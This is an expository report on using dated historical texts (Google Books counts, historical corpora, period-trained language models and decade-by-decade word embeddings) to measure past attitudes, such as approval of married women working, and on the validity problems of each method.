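# Using dated historical texts to measure the values of different eras in language models

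## What dated texts can reveal about a model's values

A language model is a computer program that learns to write from a very large collection of text, and the attitudes in that text affect what it writes. Libraries have scanned books and newspapers going back centuries, so researchers can sort text by year of publication and check whether a model's expressed attitudes change with the date of the text it was trained on. Linguists, psychologists and historians have used dated texts to study how societies change. The same methods are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on values that people endorse, because training text is one obvious source of a model's values.

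For example, in 1936 the polling organisation Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman working for pay "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". Eighteen percent approved and 72% disapproved. When Gallup repeated the question in 1969, 55% approved. By 1998, approval had reached 81% in another pollster's survey, according to Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women*.

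Researchers can't interview the people of 1936 again, but they can look for the same attitude in texts printed at the time. The simplest way is to count how often a phrase such as "working wife" appears in each year's books and note which words of praise or blame appear near it. A more elaborate way is to build a word embedding for each decade. The embedding represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, so researchers can measure whether "wife" is closer to words about wages or to words about housekeeping.

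Neither method produces anything that can answer a question. A language model can, and researchers can tie one to a period in a few ways. They can train a modern model further on books from the 1930s, which makes it a period-tuned model. They can also train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, which makes it a pre-cutoff model. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Gallup question for this kind of model by having it finish a sentence about a wife who takes a paying job. Without any further training, researchers can also tell a present-day model to answer as Americans of 1936 would have, which is called year prompting.

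These methods are unlikely to all give the same result. Phrase counts rise when authors take an interest in a subject, whether or not they approve of it. A present-day model prompted with the year 1936 can draw on what later historians wrote about that year, quite possibly including Gallup's own percentages.

### How a model learns from text

Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program compares this with the token that really came next and computes a penalty:

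$$-\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the actual next token and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose an old magazine has the sentence "a wife's place is in the home". If the model gave "home" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5. If it gave "home" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text. The procedure doesn't check whether the sentence is true or fair, so if enough sentences in the collection end that way, the model learns to end similar sentences the same way.

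Some language models learn by predicting hidden words. Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, trained one on nineteenth-century British newspapers, with the year of publication at the start of every passage. They then hid the pronoun before "Majesty" in a newspaper sentence about the monarch. The model's most likely filler was "her" when the sentence began with 1860 and "his" when it began with 1810, which is correct, since Britain had Queen Victoria in 1860 and a king in 1810. The model had first been trained on modern text, so some of its knowledge of monarchs may have come from there, but it learned to connect the year label with the wording from the newspapers. A model could learn to connect years with attitudes to working wives in the same way.

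Training happens in stages, and it matters a good deal which stage uses the old text. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model with random parameters learns from billions of tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters that was pretrained entirely on old text. It went about two and a half times through a corpus of 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. Pretraining produces a text predictor, which may well continue a question with another question rather than an answer.

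Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and converses. It usually relies on example answers from people living now or from other modern models, so present-day language and opinion can enter a model of 1913 however clean its pretraining was. Researchers call it temporal leakage when information or language from after the cutoff reaches a model that should lack it. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by accepting only answers made of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words like "the" and "this". They still had a modern model, Claude Opus, write the questions for their first thousand examples, while human reviewers looked for anachronisms.

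Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of texts. It changes the parameters, starting from those that pretraining produced. Post-training relies heavily on fine-tuning, and the two terms differ in the purpose they describe. Prompting doesn't change the parameters. It only supplies the text the model responds to, and its effect ends with the conversation.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch on one task, continuing passages from books of 1905–1914. A separate model estimated the date of each continuation from its style. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted with the date and sample passages, wrote continuations that the dating model mostly placed in the twenty-first century. It placed prose in the early twentieth century when it came from a smaller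 OpenAI model fine-tuned on about two thousand period passages, or from GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Researchers keep trying prompting and fine-tuning because they are cheaper than training a new model. Underwood and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-1914 at $1,440, and of a fine-tuning run on roughly 200 passages at $29.50. The test measured style, however, and prose in a convincing 1913 style can still express the opinions of a later century.

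### What a score could be a score of

A value probe is any procedure that turns text, or a model's output, into a score for an evaluative attitude. One example is counting approving words near "working wife" in a text. Another is having a model complete a sentence about a working wife twenty-five times and recording the share of approving completions. A value signature is a difference in such scores that tracks the date of the text the model was trained on. Identifying one requires using the same probe for at least two dates and having some reason to think that the date caused the difference. The last condition is hard to meet. When Yakura and colleagues compared a pre-1930 model with a modern one, they acknowledged that the two also differed in size, training, style and general ability.

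Now suppose a pre-1930 model disapproves of the working wife in nine completions out of ten. What has the researcher found out?

She may have found that the books and newspapers in the training corpus lean towards disapproval. This is the most modest interpretation and the easiest to check, since she can read a sample of passages on the subject.

She would need a much larger inference to conclude that most people living in the 1920s disapproved. Yakura and colleagues stress that the ability to write, publish and preserve texts was unevenly spread, and they describe a historical model as an extension of "what was written and preserved". Working wives are a good example. According to PBS's *Women at Work*, a companion page to an American television programme, the wives of business and professional men rarely had jobs early in the century, while factory workers' wives had to find them whenever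 their husbands were out of work. Business and professional households probably wrote far more of what is now in research libraries than factory workers' households did.

The finding may instead concern the model itself, which may be disposed to disapprove under other wordings, in conversation, and when advising a user on whether to take a job. This is the reading that matters for alignment, but a model can reflect its texts faithfully without having such a disposition. Its verdict might flip when the sentence changes slightly. Similarly, a present-day model that recites the attitudes of 1936 on request might still give quite different advice when nobody mentions 1936.

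Evidence about the texts, the people of the time or the model is often weak evidence about the other two, so this report treats the three separately from here on. A probe has construct validity if it measures what the researcher takes it to measure, and it can be valid for one of the three but not for another.

### The main collections of dated text

A dated corpus is a collection of texts with known publication dates, so researchers can divide it by period. Four such corpora are especially useful to know, and they differ more than a reader might expect from the shared label.

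Google Books Ngrams records how often each n-gram, a run of n words, occurs in each year's books, but it doesn't include the books themselves. Its attraction is its size. Lin, Michel and colleagues (2012), in *Syntactic Annotations for the Google Books Ngram Corpus*, put its coverage at 6% of all books ever published, and Khassanov (2015), in *Google Books N-gram Corpus*, gives a breakdown by language. But the downloadable phrases are at most five words long, which is rarely enough to tell whether an author approved of working wives or was complaining about them. Google also leaves out periodicals, badly scanned books and any phrase found in fewer than 40 books. Richter, Matteucci and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on information requirements on the Google Books Ngram Corpus*, note that the corpus's exact composition is unknown, which is a serious problem given the known biases in its make-up.

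The Corpus of Historical American English is tiny by comparison, but its compilers chose the texts. According to *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English*, they aimed for a similar mix of genres in every decade, so that a change in word counts is less likely to come from, say, a growing share of novels. Fiction, together with film and television scripts from the 1930s on, makes up roughly half of each decade's text or a little more. The same page lists corrections to the dates, including one for a text filed under 1905 that came from the 1950s. One such error hardly affects a decade's word counts, but in training data it would expose a model that is supposed to know nothing after 1913 to text from the 1950s.

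Early English Books Online covers the first two centuries of English printing. The Text Creation Partnership's *Early English Books Online (EEBO) TCP* describes how its staff had the books typed from page images, which avoids most of the errors of automatic text recognition. Selection began with authors named in a standard bibliography of English literature, which slightly favoured well-known writers. The project later added works on themes such as piracy and witchcraft, but it left out almost all periodicals. The Czech National Corpus' *EEBO (Early English Books Online)* gives a word count for the first batch of transcriptions.

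Institutional Books is the newest corpus and the best suited to training a model, because it offers full text in bulk. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe in *Institutional Books 1.0* how they assembled it from Harvard Library volumes that Google had scanned. It supplies almost 98% of the text used to train TypewriterLM, so that model's picture of 1913 largely reflects what Harvard's librarians collected. About 60% of the whole Harvard collection has a date between 1820 and 1920, but Cargnelutti and colleagues could not date 32% of it from the catalogue records.

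| Corpus | Period | Size | Content | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books Ngrams, 2012 edition | About five centuries | Over 8 million books; 468 billion tokens in English | Yearly counts of words and short phrases in eight languages | Khassanov |
| Corpus of Historical American English | 1820s–2010s | 475 million words in over 100,000 texts | Fiction, magazines, newspapers, non-fiction, scripts | *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English* |
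| Early English Books Online, transcribed part | 1475–1700 | 60,331 texts by 2020; about 730 million words in the first 25,000 | Literature, religion, politics, science and other printed works | Text Creation Partnership; Czech National Corpus |
| Institutional Books | Mostly 1820–1920 | 983,004 volumes; 242 billion tokens | Public-domain library books in over 250 languages | Cargnelutti and colleagues |

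### The instruments that define "values"

A probe also needs a definition of what counts as a value. Many studies of text take theirs from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph began to develop in 2004. Its best-known form sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Since 2009 researchers have had word lists for each category, so they can score a text by counting the listed words it contains. The theory doesn't include figures for what any past population thought.

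Surveys provide such figures, but only for the years when someone ran them. The World Values Survey, which covers family, religion, work and politics in many countries, began in 1981. The General Social Survey, which covers adults in the United States, began in 1972. Gallup's polls go back to 1935. A contemporaneous benchmark is independent evidence of this kind, gathered at the time and from outside the corpus, that researchers can use to check a probe.

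Even where a benchmark exists, it needs careful reading. The 1936 question is about as good as early polling gets, but its results survive in two versions. Gallup now reports 72% disapproving, while an extract from the published Gallup volumes in The Palimpsest's *Gallups galore* has a shorter wording and 82% answering no. The ten-point difference equals the share who neither approved nor disapproved in Gallup's current figures, so perhaps an editor counted them as noes. Our World in Data (2017) plots the early polls and the General Social Survey as a single line from 1936 to 1998, with a note that the wording varies before 1972.

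The question may also have measured more than one attitude. George Gallup thought the Depression might have lowered approval in 1936, because wives would have competed with men for scarce jobs. A later survey lends this some support. In 1977 the General Social Survey's *feworkif* question asked about a married woman holding a job when jobs were limited, and 62% of respondents (953 of 1,530) disapproved. On the usual wording, disapproval was 34% in 1972 and 24% in 1982, according to the Californian teaching body SSRIC. A good part of the "no" in 1936 may therefore have been a view about who should get the available work, and a probe that reproduces the 18% approval could be picking up either that view or a general attitude to married women working.

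No surveys of this kind exist from before 1935. All of Early English Books Online, most of the datable volumes in Institutional Books and all of TypewriterLM's pretraining data come from before then. Yakura and colleagues compared their pre-1930 model with the oldest polls they could find. Because all of these polls were later than the model's cutoff, they treat agreement as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against the opinion of its own era. For earlier periods, a historian can compare a probe's score with diaries, laws or census returns, but none of these gives the share of people who approved.

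## Counting moral and emotional words by year

The oldest way to look for values in dated text is to count words. This takes fewer resources than any other method because it needs only a list of words and yearly counts such as Google's, which have been free since 2009. Researchers have also debated its faults for longer than those of any later method.

### How the counting works

A researcher first picks words that stand for an attitude, say "obey", "duty" and "respect" for deference to authority. She adds up how often they occur in a year's books and divides by the number of words of any kind in those books:

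$$s_t = \frac{\sum_i c_{i,t}}{N_t}$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the count of word $i$ in year $t$, and $N_t$ is the count of all words in that year. Dividing by $N_t$ corrects for the large growth in publishing. Suppose the listed words occur 1,000 times among 2 million words in 1900, and 3,000 times among 10 million words in 1950. The raw count triples, but the share falls from 500 to 300 per million.

A second version uses ratings in place of a list. Volunteers score thousands of words for how pleasant they are, and the researcher averages the scores, giving more weight to the words that occur more often:

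$$V_t = \frac{\sum_i c_{i,t}\, v_i}{\sum_i c_{i,t}}$$

The rating of word $i$ is $v_i$. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "joy" has a rating of 8, "table" 5 and "war" 2. If they occur 30, 50 and 20 times in the books of 1910, the average is 5.3. If they occur 20, 50 and 30 times in 1916, it is 4.7. The rating doesn't depend on the year $t$, so each word keeps the same score in every year. This simplification causes problems over long periods.

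Researchers have tried several denominators for yearly word counts. *The Expression of Emotions in 20th Century Books* tracked joy words minus sadness words from 1900 to 2000 and divided the counts by each year's count of "the". Dividing by the count of the ten most common words, or of all words, gave curves that correlated with the original ones. The choice of books has turned out to matter much more than the choice of denominator.

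### Moral words in the twentieth century

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, applied the first version to moral language, using Google's 2012 counts for English books from 1900 to 2007. They took 304 terms from a dictionary that Graham, Haidt and Nosek had built around the five moral foundations. The terms were in six lists, one for each foundation and one for general moral words such as "good", "evil" and "wrong". About half the terms were stems like "disobe-", and the researchers replaced each stem with its three most frequent full words.

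They expressed each term's yearly count as a percentage of its count in its peak year, then averaged these percentages across the terms in each list. If they had added up the raw counts, "good" would have far outweighed "righteous". The drawback is that changes in the use of a rare word affect the average as much as changes in the use of a common one.

The frequency of general moral words fell steeply from 1900 to about 1980 and then rose just as steeply. Purity words followed nearly the same pattern. Loyalty words rose throughout the century, while authority words peaked in the late 1960s. Care words declined gradually until about 1960, except for temporary rises around the two world wars, and rose sharply after 1980. Wheeler and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rebound in general moral words reflects the revival of social conservatism under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher.

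The fairness list failed a basic reliability check. If the words on a list belong together, the frequencies of two random halves should rise and fall together. The other five lists passed, with reliabilities of 0.90 or more, but fairness had a reliability of −0.82, which means its halves tended to move in opposite directions. The fairness curve is therefore an average of words whose frequencies did not change together, and Wheeler and colleagues dropped one of their three research questions partly because of this.

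A more general problem is that the curves measure how much authors discussed a subject, not which side they took. Each foundation's list mixes words for virtues with words for vices. When Wheeler and colleagues separated the two for purity, the curves correlated at 0.99, so authors apparently wrote about purity and its violation together. The late-1960s peak in authority words was especially marked for terms like "defy", "dissent" and "rebel". Anyone who read it as a rise in respect for authority would probably have the direction wrong.

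### The library behind the counts

Some of these changes may come from which books Google scanned. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compared word frequencies between decades and ranked the words and symbols that contributed most to the difference. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the top two were the opening and closing parentheses. "Data", "model", "percent" and "Figure" also ranked high. "Figure" with a capital letter, as in a caption, became more common than "figure" during the 1960s. University libraries had supplied most of the books, and scientific writing made up a growing share of the corpus. Google's first set of fiction counts also included words from many medical journals.

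Wheeler and colleagues answer this criticism by arguing that scientific prose is fairly neutral, so more of it should have pushed moral language down, yet some kinds of moral language rose. That is a reasonable defence of the rises, although the loyalty list includes "group", a word that scientists use constantly. It doesn't defend the declines, because a growing share of science would produce the long fall in general moral words up to 1980 even if nobody's morals had changed. Wheeler and colleagues used the counts for all English books. Pechenick and colleagues recommend using only the 2012 fiction counts or correcting for the bias in some other way.

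The fiction counts don't reflect how widely each book was read, because Google's collection includes only one copy of each. A novel that nobody bought counts as much as a bestseller of the same length, and authors who wrote more have more influence on the counts. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and for most of the Second World War "Lanny" was more frequent in Google's English fiction than "Hitler". A few prolific novelists writing on pious themes could similarly inflate the counts for a list of purity words.

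### A mood index and its survey check

The rating version has been put to a test that moral word lists have mostly escaped.

In *Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Hills, Proto and Sgroi (2015) wanted to know how happy nations were before anyone ran surveys. Their extended 2019 version covers the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Italy from 1820 to 2009. According to *Measuring national mood with music*, a later study that uses their index, the English ratings behind it cover 14,000 words, each scored by 20 people on a nine-point scale.

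For the years from 1973 on, Hills and colleagues compared the index with life satisfaction in the Eurobarometer, a European survey. They had 104 yearly figures from the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy. After they removed each country's average level, the index and life satisfaction correlated at 0.53, compared with 0.36 for national income and life satisfaction. A correlation of 0.53 is respectable for an average of word ratings, but it means the two share only about 28% of their variation, and the check covers 37 of the index's 190 years.

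The evidence for the earlier years is weaker. The index dips during the American Civil War and the world wars, and the American series falls after the crash of 1929. These patterns make sense, but two centuries of history contain enough bad events that one can usually be found near a dip. The index probably overstates German wellbeing in the 1940s, because the Nazi regime censored gloomy books about itself. In the 2015 version, Hills and colleagues caution against long-term analysis because the nature of written texts has varied so much over time.

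That caution is wise because a change in the mix of books can move the average by itself. Suppose novels average 5.8 on the pleasantness scale and technical books 5.5 (both figures are invented). If technical books grow from 10% to 40% of the text, the overall average falls from 5.77 to 5.68, although neither kind of book has changed. The real index moved by only a fraction of a point in nearly two centuries, so a shift of this size would matter. However, Hills and colleagues found similar results in British newspapers and the Corpus of Historical American English, which makes it less likely that Google's selection of books fully explains the changes in the index.

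### The dispute over cognitive distortions

The sharpest argument about the mix of books concerns mental health. Cognitive distortions are habits of thought common in depression, such as assuming that everyone will think you are a failure. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues searched for phrases that signal these distortions in more than 14 million books published between 1895 and 2019. Specialists in cognitive behavioural therapy drew up 241 short English phrases, including "everyone thinks", "still feels" and "I am a", and the team produced 435 Spanish and 296 German equivalents. They counted each phrase regardless of the words that followed it, so "I am a lady" scored the same as "I am a loser".

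They divided each phrase's yearly count by the number of full stops, exclamation marks and question marks, which roughly equals the number of sentences. Then they put all the phrases on one scale:

$$Z_t = \frac{x_t/N_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_t$ is the phrase's count, $N_t$ is the number of sentence endings, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the phrase's yearly rate over the whole period. A score of 2 means the phrase's rate that year was two standard deviations above its mean.

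In American books, the typical score fell for most of the twentieth century, reached its lowest point in 1978 and then rose sharply, ending almost two standard deviations above twentieth-century levels. The Spanish score began to rise in 1984. The German score peaked around both world wars, then stayed flat until it jumped in 2007. As a baseline, Bollen and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of random phrases of the same lengths. The recent surge was well above this baseline in all three languages.

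Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, attributed the surge to a change in the mix of books. Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), drawing on Schmidt's earlier comments, explains how the mix changed. Google scanned the older books in libraries but got many newer ones through agreements with publishers, and the mix changed dramatically around 2000. Publishers sell a lot of fiction, in which characters often feel things and describe themselves. They also sell reprints of old books, and "thou", "thy" and "thee" all spiked around 2016.

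Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) estimate in *The rise and fall of rationality in language* that fiction made up about 5% of Google's English counts until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. Two of them also co-wrote Bollen's study.

In *Reply to Schmidt et al*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) estimated that the growth of fiction would have raised the frequency of their phrases by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, although the phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. When they subtracted Google's fiction counts from the English counts and ran the analysis again, the surge hardly changed.

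The subtraction deals fairly well with fiction, but less well with the broader complaint. It removes only what Google labels as fiction, and Scheffer and colleagues accept that some remains. Publishers may also have supplied different non-fiction than the libraries did, perhaps with more memoirs and self-help and fewer official reports. Bollen and colleagues say that their random phrases control for changes in the mix. These phrases would reveal a change that made phrases in general more common, but a move towards chatty, personal prose could make "I am a" more common without affecting most random phrases.

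Evidence from outside Google's collection is more persuasive here. Scheffer and colleagues compared words such as "believe", "imagine" and "feel" with words such as "data", "method" and "percent". The second group became more common relative to the first from 1850 until about 1980, when the trend reversed, and the *New York Times* showed the same overall pattern. Published English therefore probably did become more personal in recent decades, but it is much less clear whether it also became more depressed. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* found that distortion phrases were about as common in a Dutch helpline's chats during two years of the pandemic as they had been before. However, people who contact such a helpline are in distress in any year, so there may have been little room for an increase.

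### Words that change their tone

The fixed ratings would remain a problem even with a perfectly balanced collection. Scheffer and colleagues give "gay" as an example of a word whose meaning has changed profoundly, and they acknowledge that their emotional ratings reflect recent usage. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) observes more generally that a word's emotional connotations change continuously, while most scoring methods depend on them staying the same.

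The problem is worse for values than for moods. A Victorian author might call a wife "obedient" as high praise, while a volunteer today might rate the word as slightly unpleasant. The index would record the author's approval as negative feeling. Because present-day ratings reflect present-day values, a long series partly measures how a modern reader would react to old books.

Researchers can partly correct for changes in word meaning. Hills and colleagues repeated their analysis with words whose meanings had stayed stable. Bollen and colleagues relied on very common words, which earlier research had found to change meaning most slowly. Neither method helps much if the words of interest are moral terms whose meanings people have disputed.

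In *AETAS*, Wang (2025) studied the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. In the 1750s people in court spoke of someone being "brought to justice", but by the 1900s "justice" mostly appeared in judges' titles, as in "Mr. Justice Bray". The share of uses with a title in front rose from 0.7% to between 77% and 80%, so a researcher who counted "justice" as a fairness word in the later records would mostly be counting judges' titles. Uses of "transportation", the punishment of exile to a colony, fell from 2,283 in the records of 1750–1769 to three in those of 1900–1909 because the punishment had disappeared.

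AETAS uses word embeddings, rather than word counts or a language model's judgment, to place each term between mercy and punishment. On its scale from −1 to 1, "justice" is slightly on the punishing side in the 1900s, at −0.14. The result was almost the same, −0.16, after Wang removed the uses with titles. The word's overall change in meaning was far larger than the differences between random halves of one period's records. But when Wang shuffled the dates, none of the changes stood out clearly from chance. Wang also had no outside ratings to calibrate the mercy scale, and calls the findings hypothesis-generating.

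### Language models as readers

A language model processes the whole sentence, so it should be able to tell whether "justice" means a judge or an ideal. *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse* cites correlations of 0.59 to 0.77 for language models that detect psychological traits in text, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for word lists. Researchers have also begun to try such models on older writing. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* tests its method on English and Danish literature from 1798 to 1965, including nineteenth-century hymns.

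Older prose is harder for these models, though. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, found that a text classifier lost accuracy as they rewrote the same text in older styles. A leading language model also disagreed with careful human reading of seventeenth-century sources. These errors don't average out over a long series. If a model mistakes praise for blame more often in texts from 1650 than in texts from 1950, its scores will show attitudes becoming more positive even if they never changed.

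Johansen and colleagues recommend a correction that uses a small number of expert judgements. The model scores every passage, and a historian scores a random sample of them:

$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{m}_{\text{unread}} - \left(\bar{m}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the model's average score and $\bar{h}$ is the historian's. The first term covers the passages that the historian didn't read, and the bracket is the model's average error on those she did. Suppose a model finds approval of working wives in 40% of the unread passages from one decade. In the historian's sample it finds approval in 41%, and she finds it in 29%. The model is 12 points too high, so the corrected figure is 28%. (These numbers are invented as well.)

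Johansen and colleagues tried the method on the incomes of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920, using a program that predicted each person's sex from their name. The program was right 81% of the time, but its predictions gave a wage gap between men and women of 0.713 on a logarithmic scale, when the true figure was 0.822. Correcting the estimate with the true sex of 326 randomly chosen people brought it to 0.814. A study of values over time would need a new sample for each period, because the errors differ between periods. Historians would also have to agree on what a seventeenth-century author meant, which is harder than looking up someone's sex in a register.

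### From mentions to beliefs

Once a researcher has balanced the sample of books and corrected the scores, she can say with some confidence that published language changed, and perhaps that public interest did too. Scheffer and colleagues compared changes in how often words appeared in books with changes in Google searches for the same words between 2004 and 2019. The two moved together more often than chance would predict.

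Word counts can show interest in a topic, but not what authors believe about it. A count can't distinguish authors who defend working wives from authors who complain about them, and mentions and beliefs can even move in opposite directions. When nearly everyone takes a norm for granted, authors have little reason to argue for it, and they may write about it most once people start to break it. The burst of authority words in the late 1960s, led by "defy" and "rebel", looks very much like an example of this.

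## Comparing word meanings decade by decade

The words near a given word often reveal more about an author's attitude than the word's frequency does. If authors mention divorce alongside "scandal" and "ruin" in one decade and alongside "settlement" and "custody" in a later one, attitudes have probably changed. Researchers can track such changes for every word at once by training a word embedding on each decade's text.

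### Training on one decade

A training program slides a window along the text, typically covering four words on either side of a target word, and turns each position into a guessing exercise. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example "please put the knife on the table", where the program removes "knife" and the model has to predict it from its neighbours. The popular skip-gram method does the reverse and predicts the neighbours from the target. Each target word $w$ has a vector, usually a list of 300 numbers, and each neighbour $c$ has another. The model's estimate of how likely $c$ is to appear near $w$ is

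$$p(c \mid w) \propto \exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c})$$

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. Training raises this sum for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. Words that appear near the same other words, such as "nurse" and "midwife", end up with similar vectors even if they rarely appear in the same sentence.

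Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained embeddings in this way for each decade from 1800 to the 1990s using Google's phrase counts, and for each decade from 1810 using the Corpus of Historical American English. They published the vectors, and the three best-known studies of historical attitudes discussed below all use them. Reusing the vectors saves a lot of work, but a fault in them could affect all three studies.

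### Reading off a value score

Researchers usually measure how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A simple value probe takes a word's average similarity to a set of positive words and subtracts its average similarity to a set of negative ones:

$$s_t(w) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos(\mathbf{w}_t, \mathbf{p}_t) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} \cos(\mathbf{w}_t, \mathbf{n}_t)$$

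Here $P$ is the set of positive words, $N$ is the set of negative words, and $t$ is the decade all the vectors come from.

As an invented example, suppose each vector has only two numbers, and in the 1900s "good" is (1, 0), "wicked" is (0, 1) and "divorce" is (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product. "Divorce" has a similarity of 0.6 to "good" and 0.8 to "wicked", so its score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If "divorce" is at (0.8, 0.6) in the 1990s and the other two words haven't moved, its score is +0.2. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a similar probe, which draws a line from words like "bad" and "hate" to words like "good" and "love" and measures where the target word falls along it.

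The score depends only on which words appear in similar contexts, so a denial can count as an assertion. "Divorce is not wicked" brings "divorce" and "wicked" together just as "divorce is wicked" does.

### Why two decades don't line up

The example assumed that "good" and "wicked" had the same coordinates in both decades, but in practice they won't. Skip-gram training involves random choices and doesn't fix the direction of the axes, so two runs can produce the same arrangement of words, with one rotated relative to the other.

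Suppose the 1990s run rotated all the vectors by 90 degrees, so that "good" is (0, 1), "wicked" is (−1, 0) and "divorce" is (−0.6, 0.8). Within that decade, the similarity of "divorce" is still 0.8 to "good" and 0.6 to "wicked", so its score is still +0.2. But comparing "divorce" in the 1900s directly with "divorce" in the 1990s gives a cosine of 0.28 instead of the correct 0.96, which makes a slight change in meaning look almost complete.

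Hamilton and colleagues fix this with a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best fits one decade's vectors onto the next:

$$\mathbf{R}^{(t)} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{I}} \left\| \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{W}^{(t)} - \mathbf{W}^{(t+1)} \right\|_F$$

$\mathbf{W}^{(t)}$ is a table of the word vectors for decade $t$, with one column per word, and $\mathbf{W}^{(t+1)}$ is the same table for the next decade. $\mathbf{Q}$ is a candidate rotation. The condition $\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{I}$, where $\mathbf{Q}^{\top}$ is $\mathbf{Q}$ with its rows and columns swapped and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, permits only rotations and mirror images, which leave every length and angle within the decade unchanged. The double bars with the subscript $F$ measure the total mismatch, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries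 in the difference between the two tables. "Arg min" means choosing the $\mathbf{Q}$ with the smallest mismatch, which is called $\mathbf{R}^{(t)}$. A standard matrix calculation finds it directly.

After alignment, researchers can measure a word's movement as one minus the cosine between its old and new vectors. The method works best if most words have moved little. If a large part of the vocabulary shifted in the same direction, the rotation would remove some of that shift. Value scores like the one above don't need alignment, because they compare words only within a decade.

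Hamilton and colleagues tested their embeddings on 28 changes that earlier researchers and dictionaries had documented, such as "broadcast" moving away from "seed" and towards "radio". Skip-gram embeddings trained on Google's English counts got the direction of every change right, and 89% of the changes were statistically significant. On the Corpus of Historical American English, which is far smaller, they got 87.5% right, and only half the changes were significant. A researcher who chooses this corpus for its better balance will therefore miss more real changes.

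They also listed the ten words whose measured meanings shifted most in Google's English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven had actually changed meaning, but "romance" made the list because some scanned novels included advertisements from their covers. Scientific terms dominated the list for all English books because the mix of books Google scanned changed over time, so they used fiction instead.

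### Gender, ethnicity and the census

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used these vectors to study American attitudes from 1910 to 1990. For gender, they averaged the vectors of words like "she" and "daughter" to represent women, and "he" and "son" to represent men. The bias of an occupation or adjective with vector $\mathbf{v}$ is then

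$$b = \|\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{m}\| - \|\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{f}\|$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the average for men, $\mathbf{f}$ is the average for women and the bars mean distance. A positive score means the word is closer to the words for women.

These scores correlated significantly with the share of women in each occupation, taken from the United States census, in every decade, although in the weakest decade the relationship accounted for only about 12% of the variation. More usefully for historical work, the relationship stayed fairly stable. One equation fitted to all the decades together accounted for 24% of the variation, and allowing each decade its own adjustment raised this only to 30%. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980. The scores were consistently skewed, however, because occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer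 to the words for men.

The census check is strong evidence that the embeddings track who did which jobs, but a census doesn't record what anyone thought about it. "Secretary" would move towards "she" as more women became secretaries, whether authors welcomed this or deplored it. This matters for the question about working wives, which concerns attitudes rather than employment.

Garg and colleagues therefore also used surveys of stereotypes. In 1977 and again in 1990, people had rated how typical 230 adjectives were of men or women. The ratings correlated significantly but weakly with the embeddings of the same decades, accounting for as little as 10% of the variation. For ethnicity, they used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students chose traits for groups including the Chinese. Changes in the students' answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation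 in how the embeddings changed. This is one of the few tests to compare attitude change in embeddings with surveys from the time, but it covers at most fifteen traits and students at one university.

To find turning points, the researchers scored a large list of adjectives for gender bias in each decade and correlated the scores between decades. Between neighbouring decades, the scores changed most from the 1960s to the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women from 1960 on, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was no longer in the top hundred by 1990.

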